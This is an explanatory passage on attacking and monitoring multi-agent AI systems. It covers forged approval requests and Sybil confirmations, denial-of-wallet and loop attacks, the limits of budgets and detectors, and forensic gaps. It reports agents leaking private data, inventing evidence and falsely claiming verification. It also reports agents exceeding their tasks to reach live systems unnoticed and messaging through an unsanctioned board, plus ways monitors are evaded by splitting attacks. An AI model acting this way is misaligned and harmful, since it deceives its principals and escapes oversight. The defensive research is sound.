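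In a test on its internal platform, Microsoft Research found that agents forwarded invented security alerts to their human principals, whom the attacker had never contacted. Each person received the warning from an assistant that normally works for them. The researchers don't report how many people received such alerts or whether anyone acted on them, so the attack's success rate is unknown.

An attacker can gain more from an approval request than from a false alert. Many systems pause before a risky action and ask a person to allow it. If the agent writes the description that the person reads, an attacker who controls the agent also controls the description. For example, the notifier might ask to send a benefits summary to the insurer when the attached file contains every employee's salary. The manager approves because the company writes to the insurer every week.

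She has become the confused deputy, because she has used her authority to release the data for someone who lacks that authority. Her approval also makes the theft harder to find, because a reviewer will see in the log that an authorised person allowed the action and may look no further.

Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* summarises twelve months in which the company's AI Red Team attacked deployed agent systems to find their weaknesses. Getting past human approval was the failure that the team exploited most consistently. The causes included:

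- People who receive too many requests start approving them out of habit.
- One request can cover several actions, so a harmful one gets little attention.
- A series of small steps can add up to a serious action, although no single step seems to need review.
- Some systems leave it to the model to decide when to ask, so the person may never see a request.

In several tests, outside content set off a chain of actions that ended in data theft or lateral movement, and no one did anything after starting the agent. Microsoft describes the frequency as very high but gives no count of systems or attempts. Its testers were also specialists looking for failures, so their experience doesn't show how often ordinary users approve harmful actions.

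The team recommends generating the approval request from the tool calls instead of from the agent's description, and splitting combined actions before anyone approves them. For the insurer email, the manager would then see the recipient's address and the name of the attached file. A file name can mislead too, so she would also need some indication of what the file contains.

### Other agents

Identity checks between agents, such as those in the Agent2Agent protocol, have the same limit as the mail checks. Without such checks, a compromised agent can also claim a role or permissions it lacks. Microsoft lists this as a separate failure, in which the orchestrator accepts the claim without independently checking it.

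A cautious agent might ask other agents to confirm a surprising request. Microsoft Research tested an attack in which the attacker controls those agents too. The attacker registered three agents with official-sounding names, which required only the standard sign-up. Each contacted the target agent about the same invented audit, in different words and at slightly different times, and named the other two as fellow auditors who could confirm it. Using several false identities to pose as independent parties is called a Sybil attack.

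Many agents complied. One received all three messages within eight seconds and replied with the names of five agents it had messaged privately, a summary of each conversation, and the times and numbers of messages. Another followed a checklist and disclosed its earlier interactions. A third added text from the attacker to its own standing instructions, which could let the attacker keep influencing it. One agent reported that it had already completed the verification, but the system's logs showed no sign of this. The principals did not know that their agents had shared private information or changed their instructions.

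Some agents refused, and one replied that "a chorus is not a credential". If three independent agents would each confirm a false claim one time in ten, all three would confirm it only one time in a thousand. But if one attacker runs all three, they will confirm it whenever the attacker wants, so the second and third confirmations add no evidence. A confirmation is useful only if it comes from a source that the target chose and the attacker doesn't control.

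Microsoft Research doesn't give the number of agents tested or the share that refused, so we can't calculate a success rate from "many". The attacker also used newly registered agents. A compromised agent with a good reputation might be more persuasive, but this test did not measure that. In Kavathekar and colleagues' experiments, persuasive language from a hostile agent failed every time. The false auditors also had apparent authority and apparent confirmation, which persuasive language alone does not provide.

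Another test on the platform did exploit an existing reputation. The attacker got one agent to warn falsely on the public forum that a second agent was behaving suspiciously, then nudged a few others to comment and vote for the post. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, including 108 from the agent that had posted it. Some agents invented supporting evidence, claiming for example that the accused agent had been probing for access permissions. One agent called the thread a witch hunt and received more downvotes than upvotes.

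The attacker never posted anything, and nothing in the thread implicated it. The warning came from an agent whose principal had neither written nor approved it. If a company relied on agents' reports about each other to decide which one to shut down, an attacker could use the same method to get an uncompromised agent removed.

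## How a compromised agent slows or stops the service

An attacker can stop part of the company's service by using false reports to get a useful agent shut down. This is denial of service, an attack that succeeds by keeping people from getting the work they need, even if nothing is stolen.

Degraded service is much harder to notice than an outage. If the orchestrator in the four-agent company stopped answering, the manager would complain that morning and somebody would investigate. When the service only degrades, the summary still arrives and is still correct, but it takes twelve minutes instead of two and costs ten times as much. Researchers call this "denial of wallet" when the main harm is the bill.

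Hard questions, busy servers and clumsy software also make agents slow, so each form of degradation has an innocent explanation:

| Form | How an attacker could cause it | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Loops | Two agents keep answering each other | Nobody told the agents when to stop |
| Needless tool calls | A tool returns part of an answer and points to the next page | The search is thorough |
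| Long reasoning | A document contains a hard puzzle unrelated to the question | The question is difficult |
| Repeated review | An agent keeps finding small faults in a colleague's work | The reviewer is careful |
| Spent budgets | Small extra costs use up the month's allowance | It was a busy month |
| Blocked queues | Long jobs occupy a shared model or mail server | Many people are working at once |

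### Why a little extra work becomes expensive

Suppose each message triggers *b* more messages, down to a depth of *d* steps. The total number of model calls is

1 + *b* + *b*² + … + *b*ᵈ

With *b* = 2 and *d* = 8, one message leads to 511 calls. With *b* = 3, it leads to 9,841. This can happen without any agent behaving strangely, since an agent might reasonably ask one agent for data and another for a check. With *b* = 1, there are only nine calls at that depth, but a message that keeps circulating can still lead to many more. Microsoft's relay message used more than 100 model calls.

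Later calls also tend to cost more than earlier ones. Providers charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. The model needs earlier tool results to continue its task, so the software typically includes them in every new call, and the provider charges for them again. If the starting text has *P* tokens and each tool result adds *T*, then *N* calls process

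*N* × *P* + ½ × *N*(*N* − 1) × *T*

tokens of input. With 2,000 tokens to start and 1,000 per result, ten calls process 65,000 tokens and twenty calls process 230,000. Doubling the number of calls multiplies the input by about 3.5. Providers often charge less for text they have recently processed, which softens the effect but doesn't remove it.

In a small test reported in *Persistent Billable State*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had an agent retrieve a three-page document. When they added 400 tokens of padding to the first page only, the next three calls each processed about 400 extra tokens. When they padded every page, the excess grew from 404 to 812 to 1,214 tokens. The agent completed the task every time.

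Queues magnify extra work as well. In the simplest model of a queue, requests arrive at random, handling times vary randomly, and a single server deals with one request at a time. The average time from arrival to completion is

*s* / (1 − load)

where *s* is the average handling time and the load is the share of time the server is busy. If a request takes 30 seconds to handle, the average time in the system is 100 seconds at 70 percent load and 300 seconds at 90 percent. An attacker who adds 29 percent more requests has therefore tripled everyone's wait. At 95 percent load the average reaches 600 seconds. Real model servers handle many requests at once, so the exact figures differ, but delays still climb steeply as capacity runs out.

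### Tool calls that multiply

*Breaking Agents* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2024) is the early work on this problem. Agents of that period often got stuck repeating a step even without an attacker, and the researchers tried to make this failure more likely. They pushed failure rates above 80 percent in several scenarios and also used one compromised agent to trap others in repetition. The attacks worked best when placed in the user's own request, which an outsider often can't change. The attacks also stopped the agent from finishing its task, so a user would at least see that something had gone wrong.

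Newer attacks let the agent finish its task. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) modified tools to return the genuine answer only after the agent had gone through several rounds of an invented procedure, writing a long list in each. The researchers tested six models on 464 questions in a simulator.

Under the attack, each question typically took 60,000 to 90,000 tokens of output, 66 to 658 times the normal amount. The 658-fold increase is partly due to a low baseline, since that model normally needed only 87 tokens. With Llama 3.3 70B on one set of questions, the attack ran as planned and the result was still correct in 96 percent of cases, compared with a 98 percent success rate with a benign tool.

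The attack also slowed other people's work. When the researchers ran a harmless job on the same machines, its speed fell by about half on average, and by 35 to 66 percent depending on the model and the questions. The long conversations had filled much of the memory that the processors use to keep track of text. A user of the harmless job would have had no contact with the malicious tool and no record of it.

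Simulators can exaggerate such effects, because a real agent may find a shortcut. In *Clawdrain*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) put a similar procedure into an add-on skill and ran it in a full OpenClaw installation. Some models wrote a short script to produce the list instead of writing it out. This kept their output small, but they still had to process the conversation so far again at every extra step, so total input was 2.7 to 16.4 times that of an ordinary request.

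For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the estimated cost rose from 2 cents to 29 cents. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, it rose from 19 cents to $1.01, and in that most expensive setting the agent failed to return the expected result. Dong and colleagues call this a costly failure. It would also be easier to notice, because the user would get a recovery warning and no answer.

The interface partly determines what a user notices. A chat window may show each tool call, a terminal may show only a progress message, and a scheduled job may show nothing while it runs. In one successful Gemini run, the attack added nine model calls and 56 seconds. Someone waiting for a reply might notice the delay, but nobody would be waiting for an overnight job.

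In *Persistent Billable State*, by Zhang and colleagues, the median cost of 69 attack sessions with known prices was 72 cents and the highest was $3.40. The most expensive of nine harmless sessions cost 2.5 cents. These amounts are a better guide to cost than the 14,293-fold increase the paper reports from 243 runs, which is the largest figure in this research. That figure divides all the input in a session by the input of the first call, so a session that starts with a very short prompt can produce an enormous ratio.

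The harmless sessions involved a different task, though, and the attacks made many sessions longer. Among sessions of exactly four turns, two types of attack raised the cost by only 19 to 31 percent, and a third did not raise it appreciably. Most of the damage therefore seems to come from persuading the agent to continue, so it is better to limit the number of steps than the size of any one tool result.

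### Long reasoning behind a correct answer

Reasoning models work through intermediate steps before they answer. Providers charge for these steps but often hide them from the user. In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) exploited this by planting unrelated puzzles in material that a model would read while answering a question. The model worked on the puzzles, then gave the user a correct answer that didn't mention them.

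The amount of reasoning rose 46-fold on SQuAD (questions about supplied passages), 13-fold on FreshQA (questions about current facts) and 12-fold on MuSR (questions that require several steps of inference). The researchers also planted puzzles in code, project descriptions and skill files for the coding agents Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode, whose reasoning increased up to 17-fold.

A puzzle can make a reasoning model use many tokens even if it doesn't look difficult to a person. Three older reasoning models used an average of about 21,000 tokens on a Sudoku and about 8,900 on a problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. A reviewer who skimmed the source material could easily misjudge which part used the most tokens.

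Many users pay a fixed subscription, so they have no itemised bill to check. The company that runs the application pays for the extra reasoning and may see only that its average cost per question has gone up. If the reasoning is hidden from the company too, its main evidence is a token count, which shows that a question was expensive but not whether it was hard.

### Blocking that spreads between agents

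*CORBA* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested a message that made an agent repeat useless output and pass the message to its neighbours. An agent counted as blocked if it kept producing that output from then on. The researchers used two open-source frameworks, AutoGen and Camel, with four models that are now old. They ran ten trials per setting, each starting from a randomly chosen agent.

The table shows their results for different network shapes, with ranges across the four models. They adapted the older attack from *Breaking Agents*.

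| Network | Agents blocked | Turns to reach the peak | Agents blocked by the older attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star (all agents connect to a hub) | 92–98% | 3.7–4.4 | 72–82% |
| Ring | 85–98% | 4.4–5.5 | 47–57% |
| Chain | 78–88% | 5.5–6.7 | 43–45% |
| Tree | 57–92% | 4.9–7.6 | 37–52% |
| Random | 67–75% | 5.8–6.3 | 32–57% |

The star layout, which most closely matches a company with one orchestrator, failed fastest. In a separate test where every agent could see the shared conversation, larger groups generally resisted better. In groups of ten, the message blocked 30 to 92 percent of the agents, depending on the model and framework. The older attack did better than this message with GPT-3.5 Turbo in AutoGen.

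A company would soon notice that most of its agents had stopped working, but the cause is harder to detect. When GPT-4o monitored the agents' messages, it intercepted the attack less than 25 percent of the time. However, its instructions focused on violence, pornography and general safety hazards and didn't mention repetition. A simple check for repeated messages might have done much better, but the researchers did not test one.

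An attacker may need to block only one agent to stop the service. *Position* (He, Xing and colleagues, 2026) argues that an overloaded planner can disable the whole system by timing out and leaving the agents that depend on it waiting. It is a position paper and doesn't measure how often this happens. In the four-agent company, the manager could receive nothing even though the records agent and the notifier were both working properly, because the orchestrator had stopped giving them work.

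### Two weeks with live agents

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) studied a more realistic setting in *Agents of Chaos*. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break six OpenClaw agents, four running on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had email accounts, lasting memory, access to the chat service Discord and unrestricted shell access to their own virtual machines. This setup went against OpenClaw's advice not to let untrusted people talk to an agent directly.

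Most of the denial-of-service cases began with an ordinary request from someone who didn't own the agent. A compromised agent in the same system could make the same requests.

One researcher tried four ways of creating a loop. In the first, an agent spent about three minutes checking for changed files, decided that nothing was happening and stopped. When the researcher asked it to keep updating and monitoring a file, it started two background scripts with no stopping condition and reported that the setup was complete. When the researcher asked about doing the same for ten files, the agent correctly described the waste this would cause but left the existing scripts running. A limit on model calls would not stop these scripts, because they run without the model.

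In the third attempt, an agent mistook its own messages for a twin's, and the confusion ended after about six minutes. In the fourth, the researcher told two agents to keep responding to each other. They began designing a system for coordinating their work, which could easily pass for a useful project. The web version of *Agents of Chaos* reports that they stopped after about an hour, while an earlier version reports that the exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. The web version links to the chat logs, so its figure is probably more reliable. Even 60,000 tokens would be a small drain on the budget, since a single question in *Beyond Max Tokens* could use more.

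Another researcher asked two agents to remember all their conversations with her, and each began a file that grew with every exchange. She then sent a series of emails with attachments of about 10 megabytes, and the mail server stopped working after the tenth. The agents had not warned their owner about the growing storage. A server that fails after roughly 100 megabytes of mail has very little spare storage, so this case is better evidence about missing storage limits than about the models.

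Agents also disabled themselves. One had no tool for deleting a single email, so when an outsider pressed it to remove a message containing a secret, it reset its entire local mail setup. Its owner had to reinstall the software, and the message was still in the online mailbox. In another case, a researcher complained that the same agent had published his name without consent. The agent made larger and larger concessions until it agreed to leave the chat server and refused to help other users. The owner reversed this with one message.

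The study doesn't give failure rates, because the researchers kept trying until they found examples of failure. It does show that the cause of a loop can be hard to judge. Before the planned tests, an owner saw two agents replying to each other in what looked like an endless loop, panicked and shut one down. A person had in fact been prompting them every few messages. Another time, an agent kept answering emails it had already answered, only because its instructions had no rule for when to stop.

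### What budgets, timeouts and loop detectors catch

Limits don't require anyone to work out whether a slow task is an attack. Each type covers only some of the ways to waste resources:

| Limit | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Token or spending budget | Long reasoning, repeated processing of old text | Background scripts, full disks |
| Maximum calls or depth | Branching requests, long chains of tool calls | One very long answer |
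| Timeout on each step | A tool or agent that hangs | Many quick steps |
| Deadline for the whole task | Slow loops | An expensive burst before the deadline |
| Loop detector | The same call or message again and again | A loop whose content keeps changing |
| Storage and process limits | Large attachments, endless scripts | Wasted model calls |

A depth limit can greatly reduce the number of calls when messages branch. If each message triggers two more (*b* = 2), cutting the maximum depth from 8 to 4 reduces the total from 511 calls to 31. But limits have to cover the whole task, not just each agent. If four agents can make 50 calls each, an attacker can spread the work among them and make 200 calls without any agent exceeding its limit.

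An attacker can also use up the whole budget. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, the attack still succeeded against most models under tight limits on tokens and tool calls, because it used as much of the allowance as it could. When a task reaches its limit, it stops. The company avoids an open-ended bill, but an attacker who wanted to prevent the work succeeds with less effort than without a limit.

Combining limits works better. *Persistent Billable State* tested a combination of four checks before each new model call: the amount of text, how fast it was growing, the number of tool calls and the money spent. The combination stopped all 41 replayed attacks at strict, moderate and relaxed settings. Most of the early detections came from the growth check. The moderate setting wrongly flagged only 2 of 1,050 harmless runs.

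Recorded attacks can't adapt, so the researchers also constructed seven sequences with the limits in mind, most of them designed to stay below the growth threshold. Other limits stopped the sequences that the growth check missed, and no sequence cost more than about 11 cents. The researchers calculated these results from invented sequences and did not test the limits against a live attacker.

The same limits disrupted long tasks much more. A fixed cap on consecutive tool calls interrupted all 60 legitimate workflows of 8 to 12 steps, each at the sixth turn. The cap interrupted none of them when it applied only if the retained text was growing abnormally, but a separate 10-cent spending limit still stopped seven. Attacks and long legitimate tasks both make many calls and spend a lot of money, so no single threshold on calls or spending can separate them well.

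In another test, agents with a fixed 10-cent budget finished 13 of 24 tasks. The budget ran out on nine others after the agents had passed nine of the ten milestones, leaving work that nobody could use. With a staged budget, which released up to 16 cents as the software verified each milestone, agents finished 22 tasks. The researchers acknowledge that the larger budget could explain the whole improvement. Verification is still useful because a compromised agent could otherwise claim progress it hadn't made and collect more money.

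Companies can also make each step cheaper, instead of stopping the task, by deleting or summarising old tool results. On tasks that depended on earlier results, agents succeeded in only 2 of 12 cases when the software deleted old results. When it replaced them with short factual summaries, agents succeeded in 10 of 12 with one provider and 11 of 12 with the other. In a separate set of tasks, keeping the full results cost 21 to 30 percent more than summarising them.

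Few public tools include such protections. The researchers read the full code of 95 randomly chosen projects for connecting agents to tools and found that 17 had a relevant limit, but only one of those limited cost. The maintainers of the Python toolkit for the Model Context Protocol replied that the application running the agent is responsible for controlling what goes back to the model. The researchers did not examine those applications, so their results can't show how many companies have set limits there.

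## Why monitoring misses a compromised agent

Monitoring is harder than limiting spending, because someone has to decide whether an action is part of an attack. A spending limit can stop a runaway task without anyone working out why it ran. When the notifier in the four-agent company emails staff records to an outsider, the database, the mail server and the agents' transcripts each log part of the theft. The security team has to recognise those entries among thousands of similar ones.

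### Every action is permitted

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) divides intrusion detection into two strategies. In policy detection, a company decides in advance which behaviour to forbid and raises an alarm when it occurs. In anomaly detection, the company flags whatever is unusual for a particular user or machine.

Policy detection does little against the attack on the four-agent company because the policy allows each step, for good reasons. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) notes that in a confused deputy attack, the agent has the authority to act but nobody intended it to be used this way. A typical log entry records the authority (the account, the tool, the permission) but not whether anyone intended this use of it.

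The permissions on record can also be out of date, because someone may withdraw one after a long chain of delegated work has started. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* argues that the withdrawal must interrupt the agents, because a check made at the start can't detect it. Otherwise an agent could keep using a permission it no longer has, and a reviewer would still find a valid check in the log.

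That leaves anomaly detection, which needs a reasonably stable picture of normal behaviour.

### Normal behaviour varies widely

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured how much an agent's behaviour varies when it repeats the same task. Six models each attempted 19 office tasks ten times, for 1,140 runs. The tools were simulated and always returned the same result for the same request, so any difference between runs came from the model.

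The agents mostly used the same tools in the same order, with an average similarity of 0.87 out of 1. The values they gave those tools, such as search terms and dates, were less consistent, at 0.69. Their final answers matched word for word less than 5 percent of the time.

This pattern helps an attacker because a theft from the four-agent company can use the same tools in the same order as a genuine request to send a benefits file to the insurer. Only the recipient and the data differ, and harmless runs also differ from one another most in values like these.

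Yagubyan's score for values also weights all values equally. It divides the number of values that two tool calls share by the number of distinct values across both. Suppose the notifier sends an email with a recipient, a subject and a body. If a second run changes only the wording of the body, the two calls share two of four distinct values and score 0.5. They get the same score if the second run changes only the recipient, to the attacker's address.

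The score was designed to measure reliability, and equal weights are reasonable for that purpose because runs with more variable values were not significantly less likely to be correct. But a security team that treated this variation as harmless would ignore the field that reveals the theft. Yagubyan also suggests comparing only the first two tool calls with a reference run, since 60 percent of differences begin there. That check would miss a theft in which the first abnormal step is the notifier's email.

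The values were even less consistent when requests were vague, with a similarity of 0.52 compared with 0.72 for clear requests. The manager's morning question about what came in and who should handle it is fairly vague.

Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, found similar variation in 8,000 runs of four models on 200 questions. Agents given the same question repeatedly produced between 2.3 and 4.2 different sequences of actions per ten runs. Turning off the random choice of words doesn't fully remove this variation. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) notes that rounding in the computer's arithmetic and differences in hardware can still lead an agent to act differently.

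The models Yagubyan tested are old by late 2026, and newer ones may be more consistent. But when agents work in a team, variation in one agent's output carries into the next agent's input, so the whole system could vary more than these figures suggest. A more focused monitor could ignore wording and check whether the notifier has written to an address before. That would help in a company with a fixed set of contacts, but this company hears from new applicants every week.

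### A few real alarms among a thousand

Even a good detector raises false alarms, and their number grows with the amount of harmless activity it examines. Suppose a company's agents perform a million actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. The detector catches 90 percent of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the harmless ones.

- True alarms: 10 × 0.9 = 9
- False alarms: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

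Fewer than 1 percent of the alarms are real. If each takes five minutes to check, the day's alarms take about 84 hours, which is full-time work for more than ten people.

People often expect a far higher share because they consider the detector's accuracy and forget how rare attacks are, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson illustrates it with a 99 percent accurate test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1 percent chance of being ill, because the healthy people who test positive far outnumber the sick.

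Axelsson applied the calculation to a small computer network that produces a million log records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. With a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, only about 2 percent of alarms would be real, even if the detector never missed an intrusion. For two-thirds of them to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000. Axelsson assumed the number of intrusions, and a company with more attacks would see a larger share of real alarms.

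Catching more attacks barely improves the ratio of real to false alarms. In the example with 10 harmful actions, a detector that caught all of them would still give only 10 real alarms in 1,010. Lowering the false positive rate to one in 100,000 would leave 9 real alarms and about 10 false ones. Ho and colleagues' phishing detector had an even lower false positive rate, yet most of its alerts were false.

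Detection is somewhat easier if all 10 harmful actions belong to one attack, because analysts then need to find only one of the nine real alarms. If they have time to check 50 randomly chosen alarms, they have about a 37 percent chance of finding at least one.

A second detector could help much more. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, requiring both to agree would leave about eight real alarms and one false one. But the two would probably make some of the same mistakes. An annual salary review, for example, involves unusual queries and large files sent to outsiders, so it could easily set off both.

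### Evidence split between observers

Several weak signs can add up to strong evidence if one observer sees them all. Suppose an attack has eight steps, each twice as likely to appear during an attack as during ordinary work, and the steps are independent of each other. Together they favour an attack by

2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 256 to 1

An observer who sees only two of the steps has evidence of 4 to 1. If four observers each see a different pair, each could reasonably decide that this is too weak to act on, even though the evidence in their combined records is 256 to 1.

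The base rate still matters. To get the odds that a session is an attack, multiply the strength of the evidence by the odds before anyone looked:

| Steps seen | Strength of evidence | Chance of attack if 1 session in 1,000 is one | Chance of attack if 1 session in 100,000 is one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 to 1 | 0.4% | 0.004% |
| 4 | 16 to 1 | 1.6% | 0.02% |
| 8 | 256 to 1 | 20% | 0.3% |

When attacks are very rare, a session that shows all eight steps is still probably not an attack. But an observer who can check for all eight can set a much more useful alarm than one who can check for only two. Suppose each step appears in 80 percent of attacks and 40 percent of ordinary sessions. With two steps, an alarm that goes off when both appear would flag 16 percent of ordinary sessions. With eight, an alarm that goes off when at least seven appear would flag 0.9 percent of ordinary sessions and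 still catch half the attacks.

The 256 to 1 figure assumes that the eight steps are independent. If a payroll job normally includes all eight, the other seven are expected once the first appears, and the full set might be barely stronger evidence than the first step alone.

Hu and Wang (2026), in *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm*, prove a related limit for a monitor that judges one message or tool call at a time. The limit depends on how different attack messages look from ordinary ones, measured by their total variation distance. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two kinds of traffic assign to the same set of messages. It is 0 if they look identical and 1 if they never overlap. For any such monitor,

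detection rate − false positive rate ≤ total variation distance

If the distance is 0.05, a monitor with a false positive rate of 0.1 percent can catch at most 5.1 percent of the attack's messages. A more capable model can't beat that limit without more information, and even that may not be enough. In one of their tests, a detector did no better than chance when the messages were joined into a longer text, but checking how the pieces fitted together exposed the attack. Their main tests used attacks split into three pieces within one session, so they provide less evidence about attacks that last for weeks.

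Microsoft reported in June 2026 that its AI Red Team had found the same weakness in deployed systems, where two methods were highly effective and difficult to detect during a year of attacks. In session context contamination, an attacker introduces material early in a session that biases the agent's later reasoning. In incremental escalation, the attacker takes a series of small steps, which also helped the team get past human approval. Neither the early material nor any single step is clearly anomalous on its own. Detecting them requires analysing behaviour across the full session, and most of the systems lacked that analysis. Microsoft does not give the number of systems, so "most" could describe a small group.

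A monitor that covers one full session can still miss an attack that spans several. The Red Team often combined prompt injection with poisoned memory, which carries an attack into later sessions. *Magnet* (2026) describes a monitor that gathers evidence over time under each user's ID. This works for catching a malicious user who splits a harmful project across many sessions, but it works less well in the four-agent company, because the attacker there has no user account and the monitor would file the evidence under the innocent manager's ID.

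*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 case in which attackers used Anthropic's Claude Code against thirty targets, splitting the operation into small tasks that looked innocent. Anthropic identified the misuse by combining evidence from separate sessions.

### Requests that lose their source

If the security team does notice the email to an unknown address, the team then has to find out where the request came from, and by then the attacker's text has passed through several agents.

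*Weird Machine Compositors* (2026) calls this process "trust laundering" when it happens in automated workflows. Each step treats its input as if it were as trustworthy as the rest of its context. A stranger's text therefore becomes ordinary workflow data after one step, and a few steps later it can trigger an action that uses the company's credentials, even though no one explicitly decided to trust it.

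Language models can also remove the attacker's original wording as they summarise and delegate, so searching later transcripts for it might find nothing. In Microsoft Research's test, for example, such a search might miss the friendly questionnaire that an intermediary wrote.

*Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) passed claims through chains of five stages and found that unsupported claims changed along the way. According to the paper, messages without a source make it harder to tell inherited content from new additions. Attaching a separate record of each claim's source, evidence and history preserved its meaning better and reduced unsupported additions. However, the experiment concerned unsupported claims, and a compromised agent could make the record misleading by attaching a false source.

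Even a good record of the agents' work may lack the detail an investigator needs. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) describes an incident in which GPT-Researcher, an application that writes research reports, produced a report containing false information. The log listed the research plan, the web pages and the requests to the model. From these, an analyst ruled out both a model error and tampered web pages, so the remaining explanation was a poisoned document in the application's knowledge base.

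The log didn't show which function call had loaded the document. The analyst found 1,895 calls in the program's code that could have brought in untrusted content. Using clues from the log, the analyst ruled out 377, leaving 1,518 to inspect by hand, which would take hours. If the program had logged that call's details, the analyst could have identified the poisoned file. Cai and colleagues explain that developers often omit such entries because they can't predict which calls a new kind of attack will use. Full logging can also slow the program or record private data.

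Their own tool found the entry point in all eight incidents they tested, across five applications. It needs the program's source code and some labels from its developers. It also covers only programs with a fixed workflow, so it wouldn't work on agents like OpenClaw, where the model chooses the next step.

A complete log can still leave the cause of a failure uncertain. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports an experiment by a different team (Zhang et al., 2025) that used failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems, in which experts had marked the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step. The best automated method identified the right agent in 53.5 percent of cases and the right step in 14.2 percent, and some methods did worse than random guessing. According to the book, one log may support several explanations, so investigators can match a precise record to the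 wrong one.

*Audit Without Verification* (2026) cites a later benchmark in which full records of agents' work improved results by up to 76 percent over records of their outputs alone. If the 14.2 percent result rose by the same proportion, it would reach about 25 percent. The 76 and 14.2 percent figures both come from studies of failed tasks, which may be easier or harder to trace than attacks.

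*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) defines the decisive step as the one after which every feasible continuation leads to failure, and blames the agent that acted at that step. In the attack on the four-agent company, the theft isn't inevitable until the notifier sends the email, because an agent could have refused at any earlier point. Even a method that applied this definition perfectly would therefore blame the notifier. An investigator who then replaced the notifier would leave the attacker's email in the inbox, where the mail reader could open it again.

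### Logs with separate owners

The evidence in the four-agent company is spread across several records, and different people may be in charge of each:

| Record | Possible owner | What it contains | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inbox | Mail provider | The attacker's email | The agents' response to it |
| Agent transcripts | Team that runs the agents | Summaries, assignments and tool calls | Proof of who wrote the original request |
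| Database log | Database team | A permitted query for the manager | The reason for the query |
| Outgoing mail log | Mail administrator | A message to a new address | The source of the attached data |

Reconstructing the theft requires matching entries across these records. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends giving every task an identifier that stays the same throughout the chain. Each log entry would also record the calling agent, the agent it called, the permissions used and the outcome. An investigator could then trace the theft from the notifier back to the mail reader.

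However, the proposed entry has no field for the content that prompted a request. If the mail reader opened 40 emails that morning, the investigator still couldn't tell from the entry which one prompted the request. Surapani and colleagues identified this gap between authority and origin.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace agents' work, found that existing tools each cover only part of the problem. None of the benchmarks it catalogued tests the complete chain of provenance, and the descriptions it reviewed do not show that anyone could detect tampering with the records. Investigators may also receive only a finished document, without logs or agents' names. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) addresses this by having each agent leave a statistical pattern in its choice of words, which an auditor with the right key can recognise. The pattern can identify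 the agent that wrote a passage, but not an outsider whose email prompted the agent to write it.

Agents can also communicate through channels that nobody planned to monitor. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published in August by the evaluation group METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that the supposedly isolated OpenAI agents in the Hugging Face case had sent more than 70,000 messages and files through an unsanctioned message board.

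### Access that no victim detected

CERT-In, the Indian government's computer emergency response team, has described real cases in which monitoring failed. An entry in its *Advisories*, dated 15 October 2026 and rated critical, reports that several AI providers' models reached live systems of Indian organisations during research and evaluation. The agents got in through exposed credentials and connection settings, and through cloud accounts with overly broad permissions. They read business records, including personal data and confidential material.

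None of the affected organisations detected the access. Each learned of it from the AI provider, which had found it during an internal review. *Why India's Cyber Agency Is Worried About AI Agents* (Aryan, 2026) reports that "most" of the organisations were unaware, but the advisory is clear that none had noticed.

These agents exceeded the limits of their assigned tasks with no outside attacker steering them. The cases are therefore evidence that unauthorised access by agents can go unnoticed, not that hijacked agents are common. Most of the incidents with real-world harm in *Replication of Agentic Security Events* also had no attacker. In those incidents, the agent missed an ordinary hazard while doing its job, so a detector that searches for injected instructions would find none.

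The agents in the Indian cases also belonged to other companies. The victims could read only their own logs, not the agents' transcripts, so the cases don't test how well a company can monitor its own agents. CERT-In doesn't give the number of organisations or describe their security teams. Some may have had so little monitoring that a human intruder with the same credentials might also have gone unnoticed.

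The advisory treats criminal attacks, which CERT-In found through its own search for threats, as a separate category. The attackers used publicly available AI hacking tools in a campaign for money, and cut the time between first access and final damage from days to a few hours. An investigation that begins the next morning would be too late to prevent the damage. Victims that fixed only some of the weaknesses suffered larger attacks within days.

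### What agents' records can reveal

Agents can leave much fuller records than people do. An employee who reads an email and then sends a file leaves a record of both actions, but not of the thoughts in between. The software that runs an agent can save all the text the model received, every tool request and every result. In the Indian cases, access to the agents' activity helped the providers that ran them find intrusions the victims had missed, but only after the agents had read the data.

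*AgentTracer* (2026) offers more direct evidence. It treats a prompt injection as a point where an agent's work departs from the user's intention, then searches the log for the text that caused the change. It accurately identified the injected text and reconstructed the attack in logs built from two benchmarks. This is much better than the 14.2 percent for ordinary failures might suggest, perhaps because an injection leaves a specific piece of text to find. But a real company, unlike the test, may have saved only part of its logs.

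Network traffic can also expose a theft that the agents' text conceals, as the web requests in *Silent Egress* did. Traffic is less informative when data leaves through a service that the company uses every day. Salesforce's own logs recorded the Drift theft, so an expert quoted by Aryan goes too far in saying that access through business applications and cloud systems makes an intrusion invisible to security measures.

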